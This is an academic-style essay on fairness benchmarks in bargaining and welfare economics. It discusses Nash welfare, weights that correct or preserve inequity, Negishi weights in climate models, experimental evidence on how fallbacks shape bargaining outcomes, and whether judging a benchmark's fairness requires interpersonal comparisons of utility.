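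The forecast can even help the worker. If a public benefit guarantees 10 a day to anyone without a job, the predicted wage rises from 24 to 41. The employer pays the difference, and the worker never has to claim the benefit. A union that understood this would push for the benefit or build up a strike fund before the next round of wage talks.

A bargaining solution can also serve as advice. An arbitrator might tell Luke to accept 17 evenings because he would do worse in a quarrel, and the advice could be sound even if the division is unfair. Suppes presents Braithwaite's aim partly as advising two people on how to behave when their interests both overlap and conflict.

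Braithwaite wanted to do more than predict how a bargain would end. Suppes says that the moral problem was to resolve the dilemma justly, and that Braithwaite's lecture offers a rational reconstruction of the concept of fair play. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Braithwaite treated many disputes over fair shares as versions of the problem that Nash had analysed, and several later theorists, including Gauthier, tried to show that the outcome of an idealised bargain determines what is just. Braithwaite and these theorists can't defend an unfair benchmark by saying that they are only predicting the outcome. Neither can a planner who ranks budgets by Nash welfare, since the ranking is supposed to show which budget is better.

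Such a planner might point out that everyone gains from the benchmark and would consent to the change. The encyclopedia gives a counterexample from another context, in which a person in debt sells themselves into slavery, clearing the debts and giving the master a servant. Both might gain from the deal, but morality and the law forbid it.

Mutual gain still matters. The starving worker is better off with 24 than with 1, and a planner who banned the contract without offering anything else would make matters worse. Luban (1985), in *Bargaining and Compromise*, discusses agreements that end a conflict in a morally disquieting way, for example because they are lopsided, and says that assessing them is a hard philosophical problem to which he has no solution. In the worker's case, part of the difficulty goes away once we separate two judgements. Because both sides gain, the contract is better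 than no contract. The judgement that a higher wage would have been better still does not follow from mutual gain and needs a separate argument.

### How much one decision has to repair

The other common reply is that a limited decision needn't correct every earlier injustice. The controller of a priority lane has data on which cars want to enter and perhaps on how urgent their trips are, but not on why Farah lives an hour away. She may have been priced out of the city, or she may have chosen a big garden. If she was priced out, housing policy, bus routes and taxes are better tools for helping her, and if every agency tried to compensate for her commute separately, she might be compensated several times over.

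This reply is good when the decision preserves an inequity but much weaker when the decision enlarges one, because the planner is then no longer leaving things as they were. If the road authority gives Nell the place every morning on the grounds that Farah has already gained so much from the disappearance of the queue, it can't say that Farah's situation is outside its scope, because that situation was its reason for denying her the place. The limited-scope reply would at most support tossing the coin.

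The outcome also depends on where the decision begins. Suppose Nell and Farah both had 60-minute trips until last year, when the city built a bridge that cut Nell's to 20. If the planner treats the bridge as part of the background, the 40-minute gap is an external inequity and each driver gets the priority place half the time. The planner could instead treat the gap as the city's own doing, count the bridge and the lanes as one programme, and measure gains from the road before the bridge. Nell's gain is then 40 + 10q and Farah's is 10(1 − q). The product of the gains falls as q rises, so Farah gets the place every morning.

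An authority that builds its transport system one project at a time can in this way treat each project's inequities as background for the next. The drivers on Farah's side of the river can then get a small share of the total even if each decision is reasonable on its own. The limited-scope reply is therefore more convincing for a standalone decision than for one in a long series by the same authority.

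In the karma system of Elokda and colleagues, people bid for a scarce service with tokens they cannot sell, and the tokens spent each day are shared out again among the users. A city could use one kind of token for roads, electricity and heating together, or a separate kind for each. In a simplified model with two services, Elokda and colleagues prove that if the combined system reaches an equilibrium, nobody does worse in it than with separate tokens, because people can give up what they want less for what they want more.

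They worry that marginalised people might accept colder homes in return for faster daily travel and suffer worse health years later, which the model leaves out. Farah would be especially likely to make that trade if her long drive makes her value each saved minute highly. With separate tokens, her commute stays long and her flat stays warm. A single token lets her shorten the commute by heating her flat less, so her initial disadvantage in travel leaves her with a colder home.

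## Weights that correct an inherited inequity and weights that preserve one

With equal exponents, Nash welfare gave Nell and Farah the priority place on half the mornings each and left Farah's trip 40 minutes longer than Nell's. A planner who wants to narrow that gap can raise each person's gain to a different power. Elokda and colleagues call these exponents access rights and suggest using them to make up for inequities in the benchmark. If Nell's exponent is w₁ and Farah's is w₂, the score is

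(10q)^w₁ × (10(1 − q))^w₂,

which is largest at q = w₁ / (w₁ + w₂). Each driver's share of the mornings equals that driver's share of the weights.

| Weights, Nell to Farah | Nell's share of mornings | Nell's trip | Farah's trip | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 15 min | 55 min | 40 min |
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 18 min | 52 min | 34 min |
| 1 to 9 | 10% | 19 min | 51 min | 32 min |
| 0 to 1 | 0% | 20 min | 50 min | 30 min |

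Even giving Farah total priority closes only a quarter of the gap, because the lane saves 10 minutes a day and the gap is 40 minutes.

A weight of 4 means that a 1 per cent rise in Farah's gain offsets a fall of about 4 per cent in Nell's, not that a minute matters four times as much to Farah as to Nell. As with the coin toss, the shares don't depend on how much a saved minute is worth to either driver.

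On a real highway, the weights can set drivers' budgets. In the karma system of Elokda and colleagues, drivers spend tokens, which are then redistributed among them in proportion to their weights. When the tokens buy only one resource, each driver's long-run equilibrium share of it equals their share of the total weight. Farah would receive four times as many tokens as Nell and would decide which mornings to spend them on.

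### An equal starting point

The planner could instead keep equal exponents and change the benchmark. Suppose the planner measures gains from a state in which both trips take 120 minutes. Nell's gain is then 100 + 10q and Farah's is 70 − 10q. The product of these gains falls as q rises, so Farah gets the place every morning.

Any common trip length of more than an hour gives the same result as 120, because equal exponents push towards equal gains, and equal gains from an equal start mean equal trips. The lane is too small to equalise the trips, so all of it goes to Farah.

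The two corrections give different results when there is more to share. Suppose a tunnel saves 60 minutes in total, and the planner can divide the savings between the drivers by choosing where the exits go. With the equal benchmark, Nell saves 10 minutes and Farah saves 50, and both trips take 10 minutes. Weights of 1 to 4 give Nell a trip of 8 minutes and Farah one of 12, while weights of 1 to 9 give Nell 14 minutes and Farah 6. Unlike an equal benchmark, a weight has to be revised as the gap closes, because it divides each improvement in a fixed ratio whatever the starting gap.

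But the equal benchmark removes a protection that the weights keep, which is that no one can be made worse off than they are today. Suppose a new road layout would lengthen Nell's trip from 20 minutes to 30 and shorten Farah's from 60 to 50. With today's road as the benchmark, Nell loses, so Nash welfare cannot rank the layout under any positive weights. With a benchmark of 120 minutes for each of them, the new layout ranks higher, scoring 90 × 70 = 6,300 against 100 × 60 = 6,000 for today's road. Nell would probably object that nobody has ever had a 120-minute trip.

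### Where a 4 could come from

The design procedure of Hall and colleagues requires the designer to justify any unequal exponents and publish them with the decision. Several of the grounds they list don't involve anyone's level of welfare.

The clearest is the number of people behind each gain. If Farah drives a minibus with three passengers and all four people aboard save the same time, the product of everyone's gains is

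10q × (10(1 − q))⁴.

The exponent of 4 comes from counting people, and each person still has an exponent of 1. Elokda and colleagues describe a working system of this kind at Feeding America, a US network of food banks. Food banks bid for donated food with tokens called shares, and the network returns the shares spent each day to the food banks in proportion to the number of clients each serves.

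Weights can also come from legal priority. If the law gives emergency care workers twice the access of other drivers, the planner can set the exponents in the same ratio. Lawmakers may have compared the welfare of patients and commuters, but the planner doesn't have to.

Weights can also be based on investment. Suppose two households pay for a shared battery that earns 500 a year. One puts in 9,000 and the other puts in 1,000, which is all it has. With exponents of 9 and 1, they receive 450 and 50, so each earns 5 per cent on its money. Hall and colleagues note that exponents proportional to investment always give equal rates of return when people share a profit in money. That may be a fair way to treat investors, but the richer household's lead grows by 400 a year. Equal exponents would give each household 250. A planner who makes no comparisons of welfare can therefore still choose weights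 that preserve an old inequality.

Farah's longer commute is a different kind of reason to give her more weight. The planner can establish that her trip is 40 minutes longer without knowing how either driver feels, but that doesn't justify a weight of 4. Trip length alone might suggest 3, since her trip is three times as long as Nell's. A planner who thinks Farah deserves more because she is worse off is making a level comparison, and the size of the weight then depends on how much worse off she is. A planner who thinks everyone is entitled to similar access to the city centre can avoid that comparison but must defend the entitlement. Similarly, a planner who uses the equal benchmark must explain why both trips should start at the same length.

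### Negishi weights

Economists who model climate policy deliberately use weights that preserve an inequality. Their models link the world economy to the climate and search for the emissions cuts that maximize total welfare over several centuries. RICE, one of the best known, was developed by William Nordhaus and colleagues and divides the world into 12 regions. It gives everyone the same utility function, in which each further dollar of consumption adds less utility than the one before.

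Without weights, such a model favours equal incomes across regions. A dollar adds more utility in a poor region than in a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total utility until consumption per person is equal. Stanton (2010), in *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models*, quotes one group of modellers who feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment."

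The modellers' remedy comes from the economist Takashi Negishi, who proved in 1960 that maximising a suitably weighted sum of utilities finds a market equilibrium. The weight on each person's utility is the inverse of that person's marginal utility at the equilibrium:

αᵢ = 1 / u′(cᵢ).

Here cᵢ is the person's consumption and u′ is the utility that one more dollar adds. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, u′(c) is 1/c and the weight is c. Someone who consumes $40,000 a year has 20 times the weight of someone who consumes $2,000. One more dollar adds 1 to the weighted total whether it goes to the first person (40,000 × 1/40,000) or the second (2,000 × 1/2,000), so a transfer between them does not raise the total.

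The weights make the existing division look like the best one. Suppose the two people could share their $42,000 in any way. The weighted total is

40,000 × log c₁ + 2,000 × log c₂,

and it is largest when c₁ is 40,000 and c₂ is 2,000. Equal weights would give each of them $21,000.

This weighted total is also the logarithm of a Nash product with a benchmark of zero consumption and exponents in the ratio 20 to 1. A zero benchmark favoured the poor person in Owen's example, but exponents proportional to existing wealth cancel that effect exactly.

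According to Stanton, modellers usually first run the model without weights and with no trade or transfers between regions. They then calculate the inverse of each region's marginal utility in every period and run the model again with these numbers as weights. The benchmark is therefore the status quo projected into the future, even if the modeller never names one.

### Whether the weights only isolate efficiency

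The simplest defence of the weights is that they are descriptive and not recommendations. *Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon* (Nordhaus 2011) sets them so that the optimum matches a market equilibrium. Nordhaus has written elsewhere that if the underlying distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic and has no compelling normative properties". This position is consistent, but it means the resulting carbon price has no authority as advice, which is what governments consult such models for.

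A more ambitious defence is that the weights separate efficiency from redistribution. On this view, climate policy should cut emissions at the lowest cost, and aid or taxes can deal with poverty. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, gives two reasons to doubt this. First, how much people would pay to avoid warming depends on their income, so the efficient cut in emissions changes when incomes do. Second, if governments can't make large transfers, many different sets of carbon prices are efficient, in the sense that no other feasible set makes one region better off without harming another, so efficiency alone is not a reason to choose the set that Negishi weights produce.

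Lang also points out that a modeller can rule out transfers by adding a constraint that no money moves between regions, while still weighting everyone's welfare equally. Political feasibility then limits the options without affecting whose welfare counts.

Stanton's main criticism is that in Negishi-weighted models "human welfare is more valuable in richer regions". A defender could answer that the weights only convert units, as the implicit weights in Nash welfare do. The weighted total would then be a sum of dollars and would not show whose welfare is greater.

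The modellers can't give that answer consistently, because they compare welfare across time. With logarithmic utility, if consumption per person doubles over the next 40 years, a dollar then counts half as much as a dollar now, even before any discount for the delay. That is one reason these models give modest weight to future damage. Yet they count a dollar today the same for a person with $40,000 as for a person with $2,000. Stanton objects that modellers accept diminishing marginal utility between generations and suppress it between regions. The objection seems decisive against models that use one utility function for both purposes.

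*Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies* (2021) drops Negishi weights, partly because they distort the way regions trade present against future consumption. It replaces them with an adjustable number γ for aversion to inequality between regions, separate from the number that governs time. For two equally populous regions with consumption of $40,000 and $2,000 per person, the model treats the world as if everyone consumed

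- $21,000 when γ is 0, so only total consumption matters;
- about $8,900 when γ is close to 1;
- about $3,800 when γ is 2.

Readers can see the ethical choice in this version and change it. No value of γ follows from the economics.

### What the weights do to carbon prices

Lang ran RICE with Negishi weights and with equal weights, ruling out transfers in every case. Carbon prices are in 2022 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide, and Lang discounted future welfare at 1.5 per cent a year.

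| Weights | Carbon price in 2025 | Total emissions compared with Negishi weights | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negishi weights | $25 | – | 3.00 °C |
| Equal weights, one world price | $29 | 5% lower | 2.93 °C |
| Equal weights, a price for each region | $5 in Africa to $338 in the United States | 21% lower | 2.60 °C |

With a single world price, the choice of regional weights matters less than the choice of discount rate. Lowering the discount rate to 0.1 per cent raises the Negishi-weighted price from $25 to $100, and switching to equal weights then raises it to $121.

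Most of the difference between $25 and $29 comes from Africa, which has the highest climate damage relative to its economy and the fastest population growth in the model. Its Negishi weight is about one-seventieth of the United States' weight. When Lang removed Africa from the equally weighted total, the prices were nearly the same as with Negishi weights.

Lang explains the result by asking which single world price each region would choose. Africa would choose $64, the United States $30 and Russia $7. Under some simplifying assumptions, including constant marginal damage, the Negishi-weighted price is the average of these preferred prices weighted by the size of each economy, which Lang calls "one dollar, one vote". If utility is also logarithmic, equal weights give roughly the average weighted by population, or one person, one vote. For example, if two regions of equal population consume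 $40,000 and $2,000 per person and prefer prices of $30 and $64, weighting by economy size gives a price of about $32, and weighting by population gives $47.

Counting people equally can lower the carbon price, because poor regions also pay to cut emissions and a dollar of cost hurts them more. In Lang's simplest model, with a rich and a poor region, equal weights lower the price by 17 per cent if climate damage, as a share of the economy, is half as large in the poor region as in the rich one, and raise it by 16 per cent if it is twice as large. Nordhaus found that giving more weight to poor regions generally reduced the estimated damage from an extra tonne of carbon, though he was estimating damage and Lang was calculating the best price. The effect on the price therefore depends on who suffers the damage and who pays for the cuts, as well as on the weights.

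The effect is much larger when carbon prices can differ between regions. With equal weights, paying to cut the last tonne of emissions should reduce welfare by the same amount in every region, so each region's price is proportional to the inverse of its marginal utility. Negishi weights follow the same formula, but there it gives Americans more influence instead of a higher carbon price. The American price is about 68 times the African one, close to the 70-fold difference in their Negishi weights.

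The obvious objection to these prices is that they waste money. An American firm would spend $300 to avoid a tonne of emissions while an African firm passed up a cut costing $6. If the American firm could pay $100 for the African cut instead, both firms would be better off and emissions would be the same. Lang's regional prices are therefore the best choice only if such payments are impossible, which the model assumes.

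## What experiments show about benchmarks

Negishi weights take an existing division of income as the benchmark, and economists have tested how far people do the same when they bargain or divide money between strangers. Most of the bargaining experiments used students and sums of a few dollars, so they are better evidence of how people reason than of how unions or governments settle.

### How far a fallback moves a settlement

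When two people divide money under Nash's rule, raising one person's fallback by £1 should give that person 50p more and the other 50p less. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested this prediction by drawing new fallbacks at random in every round, between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum at stake. Both bargainers knew the sum and both fallbacks. In one version, they named their demands simultaneously and received them only if the demands added up to no more than the sum. In the other, they could trade proposals until time ran out.

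| | Own fallback rises by £1 | Other's fallback rises by £1 | Combined response, as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +50p | −50p | 100% |
| Trading proposals | about +30p | about −30p | 60% |
| One demand each | about +20p | slightly less than −20p | 40% |

Suppose two people are dividing £10 and their fallbacks are £4 and £1. Nash's rule gives them £6.50 and £3.50. The response measured in experiments where people traded proposals implies about £5.90 and £4.10.

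The shortfall persisted from early to late rounds and under moderate changes in the stakes. Risk aversion can't explain it, because standard models of risk aversion imply a combined response at least as large as the predicted one. A simple model in which people also care about the other person's payoff fits the main results.

The response may be weak because a random fallback feels like a windfall that nobody is entitled to exploit, or because an equal split was always available and always left both people better off than no deal. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) addressed both possibilities. Before bargaining over £10, 176 people at the University of Aberdeen earned their fallbacks by turning strings of letters into numbers at 15p a string. Some people got much longer strings than others, though nobody told them so. About a quarter of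 the time, one bargainer had earned more than £5 and would have lost money by splitting equally.

Even though everyone had earned their fallback, people responded to it less than predicted when an equal split would have benefited both. They responded about as much as predicted only when they could trade proposals and an equal split would have cost one of them money. Because no one received a fallback without earning it, the experiment can't show how much earning it mattered.

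Some people agree to split money equally even when this leaves them worse off than no deal. *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports this from sessions with 102 people in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to chat and divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs they sold for real money. The 12 bargaining situations differed in how many eggs each person's hens laid, how heavily the eggs were taxed and what each person got without a deal. The most common agreement gave both people equal earnings. In five of the situations, this left one person worse off than no deal. A sizeable share of pairs still chose it when that person gave up as much as 44 per cent of what they would have got without a deal, but such agreements were rare when the loss was 62 per cent or more.

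The deal-me-out rule came closest to the agreements on average. It divides the money equally unless that would leave someone below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly their fallback. With 100 to divide and fallbacks of 40 and 0, deal-me-out gives 50 each, while Nash's rule gives 70 and 30. With fallbacks of 60 and 0, deal-me-out gives 60 and 40, while Nash's rule gives 80 and 20. Deal-me-out uses the fallback only as a minimum and doesn't measure gains from it. That fits many of the agreements in Paris and Tokyo, although the partial responses in the other two experiments show that a fallback can matter even when an equal split would exceed it.

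These results weaken the defence that a bargaining solution is only a forecast. Nash's rule gave a wage of 24 to the starving worker who produces 100 a day. If employers and workers bargained like the students in Paris and Tokyo, the wage would be closer to 50. But they may well bargain differently, because the students met as anonymous equals for a few minutes, while an employer may have other applicants waiting and no reason to see the worker as a partner in a shared task.

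### Equal money and equal chips

Nash's rule also requires that rescaling one person's utility leave the settlement unchanged. Nydegger and Owen, in *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974), tested this with 30 pairs of male students who bargained face to face. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all ten split it equally. Another ten did the same, but one player in each pair could take at most 60 cents. They all split it equally too, as Nash's rule predicts. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given the restricted player 37.5 cents.

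The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one player and 1 cent to the other. If utility is linear over such small sums, the different rates amount to a change in the units of utility, so Nash's rule gives each player 30 chips, worth 60 cents and 30 cents. Every pair instead gave 20 chips to the player with the better rate and 40 to the other, so that each made 40 cents and their total was 10 cents lower than under Nash's rule.

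The assumption that utility is linear in money is a weak point, since Nash's theory allows people to value money in any way. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided it by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player had their own prize, and a player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning it. If the players didn't agree, neither got anything. On a utility scale built from choices among lotteries, like the farmers', a player's utility is then the chance of winning, and a bigger prize changes only the unit. Nash's rule therefore gives each player half the tickets in every game.

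The table gives the average difference between the first player's percentage of the tickets and the second's. Nash's rule predicts zero throughout.

| Prizes for the first and second player | Difference that would equalise expected money | Both knew both prizes (11 pairs) | Each knew only their own prize (8 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1, second player limited to 60% | 0 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
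| $1.25 and $3.75 | 50 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75, second player limited to 60% | 50 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When both players could see the unequal prizes, the player with the smaller prize got about 67 per cent of the tickets in the unrestricted game. That player's expected winnings were 84 cents and the other's were $1.23, compared with 63 cents and $1.88 under an even split. When each player knew only one prize, they split the tickets almost evenly.

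The even split fits Nash's axiom, but players who couldn't compare prizes may have shared the tickets equally because tickets were all they could count. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, separated the two explanations with 184 games in which people bargained over chips. Half the games were rescaled versions of the others, in which the first player had to give up two chips for every extra chip the second player received. Under the axiom, a settlement of 50 chips each in the original game should become 75 and 37.5 in the rescaled game. Among players who knew only what their own chips were worth, the average gap in the rescaled games was between 2 and 7 chips instead of 37.5. They still split the chips almost equally, which violates the axiom.

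When both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to one and 3 cents to the other, the average gap rose to 42 chips in favour of the player whose chips were worth 1 cent. Of the 41 agreements in this condition that wasted nothing, 37 fell between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

Nydegger and Owen suggested that their pairs were trying to compare utilities. The later chip games suggest a simpler explanation, that people equalised whatever both of them could count. When each player knew only the value of their own chips, an equal number of chips did not indicate equal welfare. Equal money may work the same way, as a division that strangers can agree on quickly without thinking about how much a dollar means to either of them.

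The experiments therefore don't refute the use of the axiom in a welfare measure. A planner adopts it when there is no common unit, but these bargainers had one. The results still suggest how people might react to a Nash-optimal plan. If the irrigation cooperative published how much extra income each farmer would make, the farmers would probably argue about the unequal sums, even if the planner had good reasons to ignore the differences.

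### Dividing money between strangers

Bargainers have their own money at stake, which makes it hard to tell what they think is fair. Charité, Fisman and colleagues (2022), in *Reference points and redistributive preferences*, avoided this problem by asking 2,352 people to redistribute money between two strangers. A coin toss gave one stranger $5 and the other $15, and the participant could move any whole number of dollars between them. In one version the strangers already knew their starting amounts, and in the other they would learn only the final amounts.

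When the strangers didn't know the starting allocation, participants moved $4.35 on average, close to the $5 that would make the two equal. They moved 75 cents less when the strangers did know, and the share who moved nothing rose from 12 to about 25 per cent. The starting allocation was the same in both versions, so participants held back mainly because the strangers knew it.

Nash welfare measured from the status quo of $5 and $15 could not rank any transfer, because every transfer would put the richer stranger below the benchmark. Measured from zero, with utility linear in money, it would pick $10 each. Most participants chose $10 each in both versions, which shows that most of them did not treat the status quo as a minimum for each stranger. Their choice doesn't show that they were maximising Nash welfare, since anyone who likes equality would choose the same.

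Hardly any participants chose a division between leaving the amounts alone and making them equal. Charité and colleagues take this as a sign that participants cared about disappointing the richer stranger, since a partial transfer disappoints that person and still leaves the two unequal. But if utility is the logarithm of the money received and a loss counts twice as much as a gain, the best transfer is about $2, which almost nobody chose. The choices fit better if participants object to disappointing someone equally strongly whatever the size of the loss, and so either accept doing it or make no transfer.

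The effect is fairly robust but not large. In four of the ten sessions, it was not significant at the 5 per cent level, about as many as Charité and colleagues expected from simulations with the same sample sizes. They collected most of the data in 2014 from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In 2019 they repeated the experiment with a nationally representative American panel and found a similar effect, though it was not significant at that level (p = 0.114). The choices were hypothetical except in one session, where each had a 10 per cent chance of being carried out, and the effect held there too.

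For comparison, Charité and colleagues told some participants in one session that the starting amounts depended on test answers instead of a coin toss. Those participants moved $1.81 less than the others, so respect for the strangers' expectations had a bit less than half the effect of merit.

A participant might also think that telling someone "you have $15" amounts to a promise. In one session, where the strangers had heard that their amounts might go up or down, the effect was smaller and only marginally significant (p = 0.096), so the promise explanation remains possible. In an experiment by Almås and colleagues, recipients also heard that their starting amounts could change, and those amounts did not seem to deter redistribution at all.

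The psychological cause of the effect is less certain than the effect itself. An earlier version of the study, by Charité, Fisman and Kuziemko (2015), attributed the result to participants who would take risks to avoid losses and might have projected their own dislike of losses onto the strangers. The 2022 version no longer finds a stronger effect among people who dislike losses more, and its measures of that dislike barely agree with one another.

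Charité and colleagues also asked a more realistic question about taxes. Participants read about a manager whose salary doubled to $250,000 when a larger firm took over the company, and chose how much of it the manager should pay in tax. If the raise was five years old instead of new, they chose a rate 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points lower on average, when pooled with answers to a similar question about a lottery winner. Participants may have been protecting an income the manager had got used to. They may also have thought that someone five years into the job had earned it or taken on a mortgage.

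### When the richer person's expectations count

These choices show what participants thought acceptable, which is not in itself a reason for a planner to adopt the same benchmark. If a planner leaves $15 with the richer stranger to avoid disappointing them, the poorer one stays at $5. Charité and colleagues note that economists disagree about whether to count feelings of loss as part of welfare or treat them as mistakes that a planner should discount.

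People have also defended severe injustice by appealing to what each group is used to. Charité and colleagues cite the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who studied American race relations in the 1940s. Myrdal found white Southerners arguing in private that Black Americans needed less because they were accustomed to living on little, while people who had "seen better days" suffered more from poverty. A planner who accepted that argument would give people weaker claims the longer they had been deprived.

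Even a planner who gives full weight to expectations need not preserve the status quo, because expectations change. People who lose income may mind it less after a few years, and announcing a permanent reform in advance gives them time to adjust. If people grow more attached to an income the longer they have it, the planner also has a reason to redistribute early, because a delay would make the richer person's loss feel worse without making the original coin toss any fairer.

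## Which claims about a benchmark's fairness need interpersonal comparison

The white Southerners whom Myrdal studied argued that the same poverty hurt Black Americans less, which is a comparison of different people's welfare. A planner who believes that nobody can make such comparisons has to dismiss that argument as meaningless, but then seems bound to dismiss the opposite claim too, that poverty left Black Americans worse off. Elokda and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when they ask whether to favour drivers with longer trips on their highway, writing that "making claims about the equity of the benchmark requires interpersonal comparisons." If they are right, a planner who adopts Nash welfare to avoid comparing people can't call any benchmark fair or unfair.

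They give no argument for the remark, but two premises would support it:

- To call a benchmark fair or unfair is to make a claim about the distribution of welfare.
- Any claim about the distribution of welfare relates one person's welfare to another's.

The premise about distribution is hard to dispute, but fairness may not always concern welfare. People also call an arrangement unfair when someone got a smaller share, waited longer or lost land to a thief.

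### Rescaling each person's utility

Like Blackorby and colleagues, List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, treats a comparison as meaningful only if no admissible change of scale alters its truth. A claim about a benchmark can be tested by expressing any part that concerns welfare in utilities, then changing each person's zero and unit separately. If this can turn the claim from true to false, the claim needs interpersonal comparison. Rescaling doesn't change people's preferences, possessions, trip times or histories, so claims about these alone don't need it.

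| Claim about the benchmark | Can rescaling make it false? | What the planner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Farah is worse off than Nell | yes | how their levels of welfare compare |
| Closing the channel costs Tomas more than Mira | yes | how their losses compare |
| Farah's welfare is below a decent minimum | yes | a line with the same meaning for everyone |
| Oskar would rather have Vera's bundle | no | Oskar's preferences |
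| Oskar would rather have an equal share | no | Oskar's preferences |
| Farah's trip is 40 minutes longer than Nell's | no | two trip times |
| Tomas's field is small because of a theft | no | the history of the field |

A claim that passes may still compare people in some way. Trip times relate Farah to Nell, and ratios of gains also pass, as Baccelli's objection to Nash welfare showed. The test shows only whether a claim depends on levels, gains or a shared line of welfare. It also applies only to the claim, not to the reason for making it. If someone says that Farah's trip is longer, and says so because they think she is worse off, the claim passes but their reason would fail.

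### Claims about who is worse off

Suppose the planner scores each driver's trip as minus its length in minutes, so Nell scores −20 and Farah −60. Adding 100 to all of Farah's scores changes none of her preferences, but it raises her score to 40, above Nell's, so the claim that Farah is worse off becomes false.

The claim that Tomas loses more than Mira from closing the channel depends on the units. Compared with plan B, Mira loses 5 and Tomas loses 10, but multiplying Mira's numbers by three raises her loss to 15. Even if the units were comparable, the order would depend on the alternative. Compared with plan A, Mira loses 10 and Tomas loses 3. Anyone who claims that a benchmark makes one person lose more than another therefore has to name the alternative.

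The claim about a decent minimum mentions only Farah, but List counts it as a third kind of interpersonal comparison because it depends on a zero-line, a level of welfare that means the same thing for everyone, such as the point at which a person has enough. The zero at a Nash benchmark has no such common meaning. "Farah is below her benchmark" therefore compares Farah only with herself, and its truth doesn't change when her welfare is rescaled.

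The claim about Farah also holds if the planner can fix a shared zero line and leaves only the units free. The planner can then tell that Nell is better off than Farah if Nell is above the line and Farah is below it, but not which of them is worse off if both are below it.

A planner who could compare both levels and gains might still not know who is below the minimum. The planner could know that Farah is worse off than Nell without knowing whether either is badly off. Two thermometers marked with the same unfamiliar scale would similarly show which of two rooms is hotter, but not whether either is cold enough for water to freeze.

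List's earlier paper, *A note on introducing a "zeroline" of welfare as an escape route* (2001), shows that a shared line allows limited ways out of Arrow's theorem, even if the planner otherwise knows only how each person ranks the options. For example, the cooperative could rank plans by the number of members above the line and let Mira break ties. If everyone prefers one plan to another, the preferred plan puts at least as many members above the line, and Mira would break a tie in its favour, so weak Pareto holds. The ranking of two plans depends only on welfare under those two, so independence holds too. Mira isn't a dictator, because a plan she likes less ranks higher if it puts more members above the line.

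If every plan leaves every member above the line, the line doesn't help the planner choose among them. Arrow's theorem then applies to that choice, so any rule that meets its other conditions must let one member's preferences decide.

A planner can also interpret "a decent minimum" as a list of goods. Murakami and Nagahisa (2021), in *On the resource allocation problems with interpersonal comparisons of welfare*, suggest a bundle that guarantees a minimum standard of living as a counterpart to List's line. Whether Farah would prefer that bundle to her present situation depends only on her own preferences, so that claim needs no interpersonal comparison, but the further assumption that the bundle leaves everyone equally well off does need one.

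### Envy and equal shares

Economists call an allocation envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. Duncan Foley proposed the idea in 1967, and Serge-Christophe Kolm and Hal Varian developed it in the 1970s. The criterion uses only each person's own ranking of the bundles, so "envy" here doesn't mean resentment.

When Vera and Oskar traded bread and cheese from equal shares, neither ended up envying the other. Vera finds her own bundle as good as 1.14 units of each good and Oskar's as good as 0.66, and Oskar values his own bundle and hers at the same two figures. Under the egalitarian-equivalent allocation for the reference bundle (4, 1), Oskar finds his own bundle as good as 0.75 units of each good and Vera's as good as 1.07, so he envies her. He would also prefer an equal split. Rescaling Oskar's utility changes his utility numbers for both bundles but can't reverse their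 order.

To tell whether Oskar envies someone, the planner has to know how he ranks an option in which the two of them swap bundles, even if nobody has proposed a swap. Arrow's independence axiom does not allow the planner to use this information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends using it with the example of a transfer from Jones to Smith. Jones will oppose the transfer and Smith will support it, so knowing their preferences about it helps very little. It is more useful to know whether both think Jones has the better bundle. Partial independence lets the planner consider one extra option, the benchmark, when comparing two plans, and a test for envy lets the planner consider the swaps.

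If two people divide a stock and each likes their own bundle at least as much as an equal share, neither envies the other, provided that a mix of two bundles is always better than the worse of them. Suppose Vera likes her bundle at least as much as an equal share but prefers Oskar's. Their bundles add up to the whole stock, so an equal share is halfway between them. She would then prefer the equal share to her own bundle, which is a contradiction. So a planner who uses Nash welfare with equal division as the benchmark never leaves one of two people envying the other. The argument fails for three people, because an equal share need not be halfway between any two of their bundles.

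Envy-freeness ignores differences in things people can't hand over. If Oskar has chronic pain, the trade in bread and cheese is still envy-free. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs proposed in 1995 counting talents and handicaps as part of what people hold, and objecting when everybody would rather have one person's whole package than another's. This objection needs no interpersonal comparison, since each preference belongs to a single person. But it fails if even one eccentric wouldn't mind the pain.

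Different needs cause a similar problem. If two people have equal budgets, neither can envy the other or prefer an equal split, even if one of them has to pay for adapted transport. The planner can compare how much money each has left after paying to get to work. This doesn't require comparing their welfare, but as with money metrics, somebody must first decide which costs count as needs.

When people must work for what they consume, an efficient allocation without envy may not exist. Suppose a surgeon can produce goods worth 10 in a day but needs 9 in extra consumption to make up for a day's work, while a neighbour can produce 1 but needs 2. Efficiency requires the surgeon to work and the neighbour to rest. The surgeon envies the neighbour unless the surgeon consumes at least 9 more, but the neighbour envies the surgeon if the difference exceeds 2. Pazner and Schmeidler discovered this conflict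 in 1974. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to two principles that no-envy combines: skills alone shouldn't make people better off, and people with equal skills shouldn't get special treatment for their tastes.

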